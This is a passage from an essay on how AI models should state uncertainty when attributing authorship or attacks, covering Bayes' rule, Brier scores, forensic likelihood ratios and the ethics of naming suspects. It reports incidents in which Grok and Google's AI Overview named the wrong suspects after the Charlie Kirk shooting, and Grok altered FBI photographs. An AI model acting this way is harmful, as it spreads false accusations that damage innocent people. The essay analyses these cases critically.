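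The trial is limited evidence for either side. Only 17% of the readers replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The survey asked whether readers liked the percentages, but nobody seems to have checked how well calibrated the percentages were. The DIA also did not abandon numbers entirely. Some later reports still gave percentages or chances out of ten, according to the paper that ODNI released in 2024.

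### How people and models read the words

Psychologists have since tested many of these expressions, and a review of 20 studies found that groups of people broadly agree on the average meaning of most words. The main exception was "possible", which some people read as close to zero and others as close to 50%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) used that review as its human benchmark and asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions into numbers. The models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. For "possible", the models' average was about 51%, against 37% for people. An assistant that calls an attribution "possible" may therefore mean an even chance when the user understands something closer to one in three.

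A model's choice of words may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of the average probability that people attach to each of 115 expressions. They used it to translate models' hedges into numbers, then checked whether the models sounded less sure when they were wrong. The hedges separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance when GPT-4o, an older model, answered school maths problems.

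If an assistant defines "likely" by printing "55–80%" next to it every time, the range gives the reader most of the information.

### Working out the numbers with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines what an analyst believed beforehand with new evidence. The CIA studied it for intelligence work in the 1970s and produced a handbook on it in 1975. Jack Zlotnick, a former analyst who wrote about one of the agency's studies, thought the best an analyst could do was use the evidence fully "without making more of the evidence than it deserves".

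Suppose a company finds a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder secret access) on its network. Analysts have seen the same backdoor mostly in attacks by group A, and less often in attacks by group B. Before considering the backdoor, an analyst looks at who has recently attacked similar companies and gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.2 and someone else 0.5. These starting probabilities are called priors, and they must add up to 1.

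The analyst then estimates how probable it is that the company would find this backdoor if each suspect had carried out the attack. The estimates are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for someone else, which is an average over all the groups that are not on the list. (These three happen to add up to 1, but they need not.) Multiplying each prior by the matching estimate gives three products, and dividing each product by their total gives the answer:

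| Suspect | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 62% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 21% |
| Someone else | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 17% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.29 | 100% |

The backdoor has doubled A's probability but left B's almost unchanged, even though it is three times as likely if B was responsible as if an unlisted group was. This is because the backdoor makes B more likely relative to the unlisted groups but less likely relative to A.

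If the analyst leaves out "someone else", the total falls to 0.24 and A's share rises to 75%, even though there is no new evidence about A. An assistant makes this mistake whenever a user asks "Was it A or B?" and it treats A and B as the only suspects. The "decision models" that Liquid AI and other companies sell have the same weakness, because they take a list of choices and return probabilities that add up to 1. If the culprit is not on the list, the model still divides all the probability among the suspects who are.

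The choices must not overlap either. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested what decision models do when more than one choice is right. In one example, three models each gave more than 90% to one passage and less than 10% to another. A user who asked such a model to choose between Static Tundra and Sandworm could get an equally lopsided answer even if the two had worked together. The list therefore needs a separate item for "both", as in the figures for the Polish attack.

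The result also depends heavily on how easily other attackers could have obtained the backdoor. Suppose someone has leaked its code, so that the probability of finding it in an outsider's attack is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The probability that A was responsible then falls to about 46% and B's falls to 15%, while the probability that it was someone else rises to 38%. A is still the most likely single group, but it is now more likely than not that A was not responsible. The Olympic Destroyer case shows why this matters, because an analyst who thought only Lazarus could have produced the matching Rich header would have put the probability of finding it in an outsider's attack close to zero.

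New evidence updates the probabilities in the same way. Suppose the code has not leaked, and the company now traces the intruder's servers to a supplier that B often uses. The analyst puts the probability of this clue at 0.1 if A was responsible, 0.5 if B was, and 0.1 if someone else was. Starting from 62%, 21% and 17%, B rises to about 57% and A drops to 34%. An assistant that had named only A would have to reverse itself, whereas one that gave the full list would already have told the user to keep B in mind. The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent given who the culprit is. If the analyst linked the supplier to B only because of the backdoor, using both would count the same clue twice.

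### Why the Brier score rewards honest numbers

Users need to know whether an assistant's probabilities are reliable. They can't judge this from a single 62% estimate, because A may be innocent even if the estimate was sensible. But a developer can score hundreds of estimates once the answers are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error, so lower is better. An analyst who gives A a 60% probability scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if A did it and 0.6², or 0.36, if A did not.

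Squaring the errors removes the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose that the analyst really believes there is a 60% chance that A did it. The last column shows the score that the analyst should expect, on average, from stating different numbers:

| Stated chance that A did it | Score if A did it | Score if A did not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
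| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, analysts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an analyst believes *p* but states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The analyst cannot change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty itself, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Without the squaring, the analyst would do better to exaggerate. Someone who believes 60% would have an expected error of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Marking answers simply right or wrong has a similar effect, and *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that it rewards language models for guessing.

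With several suspects, the analyst squares the error on each and takes the average. The 62%, 21% and 17% from the intrusion would score about 0.07 if A did it and 0.35 if B did. Naming A with certainty would score 0 if A did it and 0.67 if A did not.

An assistant's probabilities can be scored only if the truth comes out. US prosecutors did not charge anyone over the 2018 Olympic cyberattack until 2020, and the question of who took the photograph *The Terror of War* may never be settled. The cases that do get settled may also be easier than average, so a good score on them could overstate the assistant's accuracy.

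### How much the exact number adds

Friedman and colleagues used the Brier score to test whether precise numbers contain real information. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider band and measured how much worse the scores became. They did the same for the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants each year:

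| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven bands of Directive 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three equal bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two equal bands, as when analysts write only "we assess" | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding hurt superforecasters so much partly because they were often nearly certain and right. A forecaster who says 98% and is right scores 0.0004, but rounding that forecast to 83%, the middle of the top third, makes the score about 70 times worse.

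For attribution, these results support using numbers instead of bare confidence levels much more clearly than they support using exact numbers instead of Directive 203's bands. An average forecaster lost almost nothing by using the official bands. When the evidence cannot settle a question, the probabilities it supports will also usually be far from 0% and 100%, so rounding them does less harm. Saying "60%" is therefore much better than saying "moderate confidence", though there is little further benefit in saying "62%".

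Unlike attribution questions, the tournament's questions were about future events and had clear answers within months. Friedman and colleagues expect that judging past or present facts would be easier, but they had no data to test this. The participants were people who had practised on scored questions, and the results don't show that a language model's probabilities are as informative as theirs.

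### How users read a chatbot's percentages

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people answers from three older models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities, which users do not normally see, distinguished them much better. People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers selected answers whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's trust followed accuracy more closely. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. An assistant that lists several suspects should therefore not write a long paragraph about each.

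Percentages can also confuse people. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, most of whom preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". But some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between meanings during the interview. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source indicators slightly affected how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

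The topics were gardening, maths and medicine, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test with lists of suspects. Still, an assistant can avoid the confusion found in the interviews by saying what the number refers to, as in "a 60% chance that group A carried out the intrusion". General warnings are a weak substitute. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), readers gave AI advice an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5 and generally found it credible whichever disclaimer came with it.

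### Are the priors invented?

Critics can reasonably ask where the 0.3 for group A came from. John Maynard Keynes wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of uncertain political and economic events, and concluded, "We simply do not know." *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) presents the counterargument that every event is unique in some way, and that its probability depends on which similar events one compares it with. Analysts can therefore set a prior, but they have to choose the comparison. An analyst of the Polish case could start from all recent attacks on Polish organisations or only from destructive attacks on European energy companies, and the two would give different priors.

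A prior affects an attribution even when nobody writes it down. ESET's attribution of the Polish attack already relied on a base rate. Writing the prior down at least lets the user disagree with it.

The assistant can also try several priors and report the range. In the intrusion case, lowering A's prior to 0.2 and giving the difference to "someone else" lowers A's result to 50%. Raising A's prior to 0.4 and taking the difference from "someone else" raises A's result to 71%. A is the most likely suspect in both cases, so the ranking does not depend on the exact prior. But if A's prior is 0.2 and the backdoor has also leaked, "someone else" comes out at 50% and A at 33%. If the assistant cannot rule out that combination, it should say that it does not know who is most likely.

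Sometimes even a probability range would be made up. Giving odds on who took *The Terror of War* requires some idea of how often news agencies credit the wrong photographer, and of how probable the surviving footage would be if each of the three men had taken the picture. Kent advised writing only "possible" in such cases.

### Numbers that look too exact

In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

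The tournament partly bears him out. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts near the middle of the scale into seven equal bands, the error rose by only 1–2%. The forecasters seem to have known this, since about three-quarters of their numbers were multiples of five. An assistant should round in the same way and give a range where one assumption makes a large difference. For the intrusion, it might write:

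> The backdoor points towards group A, but other attackers could have obtained it. I estimate a 45–60% chance that A carried out the intrusion, 15–20% for B, and 15–40% for a group I have not considered. The low figure for A applies if the backdoor's code has leaked, and the high one if it has not. I based the starting odds on recent attacks against similar companies, which are a rough guide. If the intruder's servers match the ones B usually rents, B would probably become the most likely suspect.

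The user can see which assumption produces the range and what to check next. But a range doesn't help if the model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time, and were most overconfident on hard questions. Overconfidence is a more serious problem than false precision because rounding doesn't correct it.

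### Readers who keep only the top name

A user may read the whole list and then tell a colleague that "the AI said it was A". People rely heavily on a model's preferred answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, though they mostly lacked the knowledge to do better alone. Lists of alternatives also take more effort to use. In *Agentic Path Maps*, participants who saw several analyses spent much longer on them and found the task more demanding.

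Even experts can dislike answers that give several possibilities. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) collected comments from 158 participants who had treated simulated patients with AI advice. Only six, most of whom had received several options, described confusion or discomfort when the options conflicted. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Some frustration may be unavoidable when people learn that the evidence conflicts.

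The order of the answer can reduce the problem. If group A has a 46% probability of being responsible, the assistant should first say that A was probably not responsible, and then that A is the most likely single group. A user who remembers only the first sentence will then remember something true.

This matters most when the suspect is a private person. Even if a style test with a 1% error rate flags the former colleague, the low base rate leaves only about a 9% chance that they wrote the letter. An answer that names only the most likely person could still name the colleague, because nobody else has been tested. An answer with probabilities would begin with the 91% chance that someone else wrote it. But staff who already suspect the colleague may treat the 9% as confirmation. The calculation also needs a test with a known error rate. An assistant that has only a one-page letter and a few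 old emails has no such test, so it should not give a percentage.

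## The case for weighing the evidence without giving a verdict

A linguist can judge how closely the anonymous letter resembles the former colleague's emails, but probably doesn't know who had access to the accounts, who bore a grudge, or who was on holiday when the letter appeared. The rule in forensic science is that the expert says how strongly the findings favour one explanation over another, and the judge or jury, who hear the rest of the evidence, decide which explanation is true. An assistant that followed this rule would tell the user how strongly the resemblance suggests that the colleague wrote the letter, and leave the user to decide who did.

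The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) set out the rule in its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). The Dutch national laboratory had worked this way since 2010, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) gives similar guidance to experts in England and Wales.

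### How linguists compare texts

Linguists look for habits that a writer repeats and that most other people lack. Grant (2022), in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, traces the method back to disputed confessions. Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 for murdering his baby daughter. The linguist Jan Svartvik later studied the statements police had written down for Evans and found that the disputed passages contained more of certain clause types associated with police language. Svartvik reported only this correlation and said he could not hope to reach a firm legal conclusion.

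Malcolm Coulthard used a similar clue in the case of Derek Bentley, whose conviction was overturned on appeal in 1998. Bentley's supposed confession put "then" after the subject, as in "I then". Coulthard checked 1.5 million words of spoken English and found that people more often say "then I", while police officers favoured "I then". Without that check, nobody could have said whether the habit was unusual.

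An analyst may compare spelling, punctuation, favourite words, sentence structure, and how a writer opens a message or changes the subject. In a stylistic analysis, the analyst reads the texts and picks out whatever looks distinctive. In a stylometric analysis, a program counts the same features in every case, such as short runs of letters or very common words like "of" and "the". Common words are useful because they vary little with topic and writers rarely choose them deliberately. A program is easier to test than a human reader, but its results can be harder to explain. In a 2013 dispute over a will, a judge dismissed a heavily computational analysis, apparently in part because the expert could not explain how it reached its result. An assistant that says only "the styles match" also gives a result without explaining it.

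The difficulty also depends on whether the task is attribution or verification. In attribution, the analyst has several candidates and looks for the one whose writing is closest to the disputed text. In verification, the analyst has one candidate and must decide whether that person wrote it. Verification is harder because there is no principled threshold for how similar two texts must be to share an author. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, where they used a language model to score how similar two styles are. The scores also depend on the disputed text's length, topic and genre. These effects don't matter when ranking several candidates for the same text, but a single score reveals little until researchers adjust for them. The letter is a verification case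 because the user has supplied emails from only one person.

Grant notes that investigators who supply a list of suspects are responsible for showing that the author is on it. The linguist can then give a conditional opinion, such as that the evidence for A is stronger than for anyone else on the list. An assistant can do the same when a user supplies the list.

Several things can make a comparison unreliable:

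- **Genre.** People write differently in a formal complaint and a quick email, so differences between the letter and the emails may not mean different authors.
- **Length.** Standard methods struggle with texts under 500 words, but the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248.
- **Editing.** In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos. Russia's linguistic experts argued that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of the sections of the award. Coulthard and Grant replied that several people had probably worked on each section, and in 2020 an appeal court in The Hague largely agreed.
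- **Imitation.** Someone who wants to frame the colleague can copy obvious habits, such as a favourite phrase. Habits in how a writer organises a text may be harder to fake because people notice them less.

Chatbots add to the editing problem. Mikros reports that their writing is usually more grammatically standard than people's and often lacks the irregularities that identify an author.

The analyst also needs comparison texts by the kind of people who might have written the letter. If everyone in the finance department writes "going forward", the phrase cannot distinguish the colleague from the rest of the department, however rare it is elsewhere. Such data take work to collect. Queralt, in *The creation of Base Rate Knowledge of linguistic variables*, measured how common certain features are in texts from Spain, but few companies will have comparable figures for their own staff.

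### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio combines how similar two texts are with how unusual the similarity is:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the findings if the suspect wrote the text) ÷ (probability of the findings if someone else did)

Suppose the letter has an unusual combination of spellings and phrases. There is a 50% chance that it would contain them if the colleague wrote it, and a 0.05% chance if another possible writer did. The features are therefore 1,000 times as probable if the colleague is the author (0.5 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,000). If this ratio were 1, the features wouldn't help identify the author, and if it were below 1, they would favour someone else.

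The chance that the colleague wrote the letter also depends on the odds before the comparison. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio. If the colleague is one of 10,000 people who are equally likely to have written the letter, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 9,999, or a chance of about 9%. If there are only ten such people, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 1,000 to 9, or a chance of about 99%.

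| Equally likely writers, including the colleague | Chance before the comparison | Chance after a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9% |

The linguistic evidence is the same in every row. The spreadsheet quoted in the letter may have been open to only ten people, or it may have already leaked to thousands of customers. The IT department may know which is true, but a linguist who has only the texts does not.

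A ratio of 1,000 means odds of 1,000 to 1 that the colleague wrote the letter, or a 99.9% chance, only if the colleague and one other person were equally likely to have written it beforehand. With 10,000 equally likely writers, there is a 91% chance that someone else wrote it. People who read the ratio as the odds of guilt confuse the probability of the features if the colleague wrote the letter with the probability that the colleague wrote it, given the features. Statisticians call this common mistake transposing the conditional, and it is also known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator recommends that reports include a standard warning that strong support for one explanation does not by itself make it more likely than the other.

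The ratio also depends on the alternative explanation. If the alternative is that someone imitated the colleague, the chance of finding the colleague's habits in the letter might be 50% under both explanations, and the ratio would be 1 instead of 1,000. The forged header in Olympic Destroyer was likewise no help in distinguishing Lazarus from a group trying to frame it. ENFSI points out that both explanations in a ratio may be false, and that the ratio gives no information about any others.

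### What the guidelines ask experts to write

ENFSI requires experts to consider at least two competing explanations, and to report the probability of the findings and not of the explanations. They may give the ratio as a number or choose a phrase from a scale. The British regulator has its own scale, which differs from ENFSI's illustrative one:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: the findings are... | Forensic Science Regulator: the observations are... |
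|---|---|---|
| About 2 | slightly more probable | no more probable |
| 3–10 | slightly more probable | slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | more probable | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | appreciably more probable | much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | much more probable | very much more probable |

"Much more probable" means hundreds of times more probable on one scale and thousands of times on the other. An assistant that uses the phrase should say which range it means.

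The Forensic Science Regulator also says that the form of the answer should depend on the quality of the data. An expert with a good, relevant data set should report a number. An expert with limited data should give only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". An expert who has only experience should use words, explain that other experts may disagree, and say so if their own judgement is untested. Readers should not convert the words back into a number. The regulator doubts that a single observation could justify a ratio above 1,000 without good data.

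One experiment suggests how large a ratio a short text can support. *Validation in Forensic Text Comparison* (2024) paired Amazon reviews of beauty products with reviews of films and television, each 700–800 words long. A statistical model compared how often the reviews in each pair used 140 common words and punctuation marks. When the researchers set up the model with pairs on these same two topics, ratios that favored the correct answer mostly stayed below about 1,000, and ratios that favored the wrong answer stayed below about 100. When they set it up with other topics, the misleading ratios grew, and in some runs the model's output was worse than no information. The ratio of 1,000 in the example is therefore optimistic for a one-page letter.

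The regulator warns experts against using the phrase "consistent with" when they have only one explanation to consider. The letter may be consistent with the colleague's style and also with the styles of half the people in the office.

### What an assistant could say

For the letter, the assistant has a few emails, no comparison population and no test of its own accuracy. It should use words and keep them modest:

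> The letter and your colleague's emails both use "in regards to" and put two spaces after a full stop. The letter avoids contractions, which the emails use often, but that may be because it is more formal. My impression is that the shared habits are slightly more likely if your colleague wrote the letter than if another member of staff did, but I have no figures for how common they are in your company. If someone imitated your colleague or used a chatbot, the comparison may be worthless. The comparison can't establish who wrote the letter, because that also depends on how many people knew about the events it describes. The IT department may be able to trace the file.

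The user could also make the comparison fairer by pasting in emails from several people with the names removed. Grant describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined prints from their own past cases. When the researchers added a story about where the prints came from, the examiners contradicted their earlier conclusions in two-thirds of the cases. A user who writes "we all think it was him" may influence an assistant in a similar way.

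For the invented intrusion, the estimates used earlier make the backdoor twice as probable if group A was responsible as if group B was. The servers are five times as probable if it was B. If the two clues are independent, together they favour B over A by 2.5 to 1. ENFSI would call that weak support for B, and the regulator would say that it does not help to decide between them. The clues do more to separate B from an unlisted group, by 15 to 1. Since these figures are only estimates, the assistant should again use words:

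> The backdoor slightly favours group A over group B, because published reports mention it more often in A's attacks. The servers favour B, which often rents from the same supplier. Together, the clues barely distinguish A from B. Either group explains them better than an attacker with no link to this backdoor or supplier would, unless the backdoor's code has leaked or someone is copying these groups. I'm relying on published reports and have no measured rates. To decide who was responsible, you would also need to consider who had a reason to attack you and what else is in your logs.

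If the user has no particular suspects, the assistant can instead list possible explanations for what is in the logs. The Forensic Science Regulator calls this an investigative opinion and requires experts to make clear that it gives the evidence no weight. The list can still help the user decide what to check next.

### Can a model supply a ratio at all?

Critics can object that a likelihood ratio needs measurements, which an assistant rarely has. Forensic scientists disagree about whether measurements are necessary. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that experts should calculate ratios from data rather than base them on personal belief. ENFSI accepts personal estimates if the expert can justify them from documented knowledge.

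There is good reason to be strict. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which handwriting examiners misjudged how common certain features were by an average of 20 percentage points. Suppose the colleague always uses a spelling that 25% of the staff share. The likelihood ratio is 4, but an examiner who thinks only 5% share it will get 20. With three independent features and the same error on each, a ratio of 64 becomes 8,000.

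A method that looks objective can also be wrong. In the early 1990s, defence lawyers in Britain and Ireland used a technique called CUSUM, which plotted sentence lengths against counts of short words. If the two lines diverged, a second author had supposedly added something. CUSUM helped to persuade the Court of Appeal in London that one conviction was wrongful, but five academic studies soon found serious faults in it. Language models can be just as unreliable. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of three small models was right 8% of the time at choosing among 15 authors without seeing any of their writing, barely better than chance.

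The lack of measured error rates is a decisive objection to an assistant that prints "1,000" after reading a letter, but a weaker one to an assistant that lists the similarities and differences and says it cannot measure their weight. Developers could also measure the error rates by giving the assistant many pairs of texts by known authors, matched to the case in length and genre, and recording how strongly it favours the wrong answer. Without such tests, even "slightly more probable" is a guess. The regulator says of experts that "apologetic silence is preferable to giving misleading answers", and the assistant should likewise leave the phrase out if it cannot explain the guess.

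### Will users turn the ratio into a verdict?

Someone who already suspects the colleague may read "slightly more probable" as a yes. Research on jurors somewhat supports this worry, but it also shows the opposite mistake. Morrison and colleagues quote an earlier review which found that jurors often undervalue forensic evidence and vary widely in how they read verbal expressions. In experiments that Grant describes, students acting as jurors changed their minds less than the likelihood ratios justified, and some treated weak evidence of guilt as evidence of innocence. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how people understand likelihood ratios and concluded that the papers do not show which way of presenting the ratios works best.

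Unlike a written expert report, an assistant can ask the user how many other people could have written the letter and calculate the probability that the suspect wrote it. If it had a tested likelihood ratio, it could show that the same evidence gives a probability of 99% with ten possible writers and 9% with 10,000. The user would then see that the number of possible writers matters as much as the style.

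Staff may already suspect the colleague because the letter "sounds like" him or her. Combining that suspicion with a ratio based on the same phrases would count the clue twice, so the assistant should first ask why they suspect the colleague.

### When nobody else has the rest of the evidence

Many users want a judgement because, like the wind farm's operator, they have to act on the answer. In court, the expert can stop at the ratio because a jury will make the judgement. Grant argues that even an expert who reports a 90% chance of a match does 90% of the jury's job. An assistant's user may have no jury and no further evidence. Someone who asks who attacked the Polish energy sites knows only what the news reports say, and the assistant can read the same reports and more. If the assistant weighs each clue but gives no verdict, it leaves the hardest step, reaching a judgement, to the user,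 who is less able to do it.

Whether an assistant should stop short of a verdict therefore depends on who knows more about the rest of the case. The company knows more about the letter, because it can find out who opened the spreadsheet and who was in the building. With the Polish attack, the assistant can weigh the clues first and then give its own estimate, so that a reader who disagrees can still use the comparison. The intrusion is a mixed case, because the user has logs that the assistant hasn't seen, but the assistant may know far more about the groups.

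## The case for withholding names or reporting only what others have concluded

An assistant that tells the staff the writing habits in the letter are "slightly more probable" if the former colleague wrote it has given them a name that appears to have expert support. According to two related views, the assistant should stop before making that comparison.

On the first view, an assistant should never be the first to publicly accuse an identifiable person, whatever the evidence suggests. The second view covers every kind of suspect, including states and groups of hackers. It allows the assistant to pass on a name only in a sourced report of who attributed the act, when, with what confidence, and who disputes it. The assistant adds no estimate of its own. For the Polish attack, it would list only what ESET, Dragos, CERT Polska and the governments concluded, with dates. For the letter, it would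 name nobody under either view, because nobody has published a finding.

### Existing rules on naming suspects

The presumption of innocence binds courts and officials. The state has to prove guilt, and until it does, its officials must not speak of a suspect as guilty. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because senior police officers had told a press conference that a man had helped to instigate a murder, although no court had tried him. Private citizens are freer to say whom they suspect, within the limits of defamation law. Assistants are not officials either, so extending the rule to them relies on an analogy. An accusation from a trusted source harms the accused before anyone has tested it, and people seem to trust chatbots. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine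 more than a stranger on social media.

Newsrooms have looser rules. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, asks reporters in its code to consider the implications of identifying suspects before they face charges, but does not forbid it. In 2021 the Associated Press stopped naming suspects in short reports on minor crimes because it rarely covered how those cases ended, so a report of an arrest could stay online for years with no mention of an acquittal. Assistants don't follow up on their answers either, so the same reason for withholding names applies to them.

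A newspaper that names someone before the police do relies on its own checks. An article in the AI Incident Database lists some checks that AI cannot do alone, including calling local officials and authenticating images. A reporter would normally also ask the accused for a reply.

Wikipedia's policy on living people combines the two views. Editors may not publish their own deductions about anyone. If several reliable sources have documented a serious allegation against a public figure, the article should include it, along with any denial. Editors must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that someone who is not a public figure has committed or been accused of a crime, unless a court has convicted that person.

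The case of Richard Jewell shows why a good source may not be enough to justify naming a private person. Jewell was a security guard who found a bomb at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. Three days after it exploded, a local newspaper reported that the FBI suspected him. The report was accurate, but Jewell was innocent. Reporters hounded him for almost three months before prosecutors cleared him, and another man pleaded guilty to the bombing in 2005. An assistant following the second view would have named Jewell, with a correct source and date.

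### What a hedged accusation does to a reputation

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested whether a newspaper can harm someone without accusing them. Participants gave their impressions of people after reading headlines that made a direct accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), turned it into a question, denied it ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"), or were neutral. According to *There was not, they did not*, readers thought worse of people after a question or a denial than after a neutral headline, and both could do as much damage as the accusation itself.

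Kapferer, who reviews research on rumours and denials, describes a milder effect. Innuendo persuaded people less than a direct accusation but still left a negative impression, even when the source had little credibility. So a hedge probably reduces the harm without removing it, and a notice that "AI can make mistakes" may not help the accused much.

A follow-up, *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982), suggests why. The researchers played male students recorded interviews with women. In some, the interviewer asked only questions that suited an extrovert, such as what the woman would do to liven up a party. In others, the questions suited an introvert. Students who heard the questions but none of the answers still rated the women as more extroverted after the extrovert questions (4.98 on a seven-point scale) than after the introvert ones (3.77), even though they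 recognised that the questions were biased. They apparently assumed that the interviewer had some reason for asking. In a second experiment, the researchers told listeners that the questions had been drawn at random from a fishbowl, and those who heard only the questions then ignored what the questions implied.

Staff who read the colleague's name in an assistant's answer may likewise assume that the assistant had grounds for choosing it, when it has the name only because one of them typed it in. Saying so at the start of the answer might have the same effect as the fishbowl, though nobody seems to have tested this.

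Some corrections work better than others. In experiments described in Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, people read a news story that cast suspicion on a son. A correction worked better on readers who had been told outright that he was a suspect than on those who had only picked up a hint. In Nyhan and Reifler (2021), people read innuendo about why a fictional Alaskan state senator had resigned. Giving them a different explanation for the resignation did more to clear him than strong evidence against the innuendo.

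That is discouraging for questions the evidence cannot settle, because the true explanation may never be found. But the damage may not last. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, found mixed evidence that retracted allegations continue to affect people's impressions, and an earlier study found no such evidence in four experiments. However, these studies used invented people, and someone reading about a colleague they already dislike may be harder to persuade with a retraction.

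### Two wrong names after the shooting of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, named a suspect before the authorities did. CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect. According to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025), Grok claimed that investigators had identified a registered Democrat living in Utah, and attributed this to outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*.

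The man was a 77-year-old Canadian. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, traces the error to an account that posed as a television station in Reno and posted his name and photograph. By the time Grok posted that it had misidentified the suspect, X users were circulating a wrong name and face themselves. Grok's posts about the Canadian seem to have disappeared.

The second error came from Google's AI Overview, the summary that sometimes appears above search results. On the evening after the shooting, CBS News searched for the last person who asked Kirk a question. The summary wrongly identified him as the person of interest the FBI was seeking. By the next morning, the same search no longer produced the claim. Google said its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. Anyone who had read the summary the night before would have had to search again to learn it was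 wrong.

Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of the FBI's photographs. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then warned that AI seemed to have altered it, distorting the clothing and face. Such a picture could lead people to suspect someone who resembles the invented face.

Neither view would automatically have protected the Canadian. The impostor account had made the accusation before Grok did, and Grok's claim had the form of a sourced report. The second view works only if the assistant opens the source and confirms that it contains the claim. If the claim is about a private person, the source should also be official, such as a police statement or a court record.

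The number of people who use these systems is a further reason for caution. When a newspaper names the wrong person, its editors can correct the article that everyone has read. A chatbot may give the same wrong name to thousands of people in private conversations, and the developer usually has no practical way to send each of them a correction. If two neighbours ask the same model and get the same name, each may also treat the other's answer as confirmation, even though the two answers are not independent.

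### When the right name does the harm

Greater accuracy makes the other approaches to attribution safer, but it doesn't make it safer to unmask an anonymous writer. If an anonymous letter accuses managers of fraud, for example, correctly naming a former colleague as the writer lets the managers sue that person or disparage them to future employers.

This has happened with human investigators instead of chatbots. In 2016 Barclays, a British bank, received anonymous letters criticising a senior appointment. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them. The team failed, but in 2018 British regulators fined Staley about £642,000 for the attempt. They held that his conflict of interest should have kept him away from the matter. The regulators saw a problem even in a failed attempt, because potential whistleblowers may stay silent if they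 think management will try to identify them.

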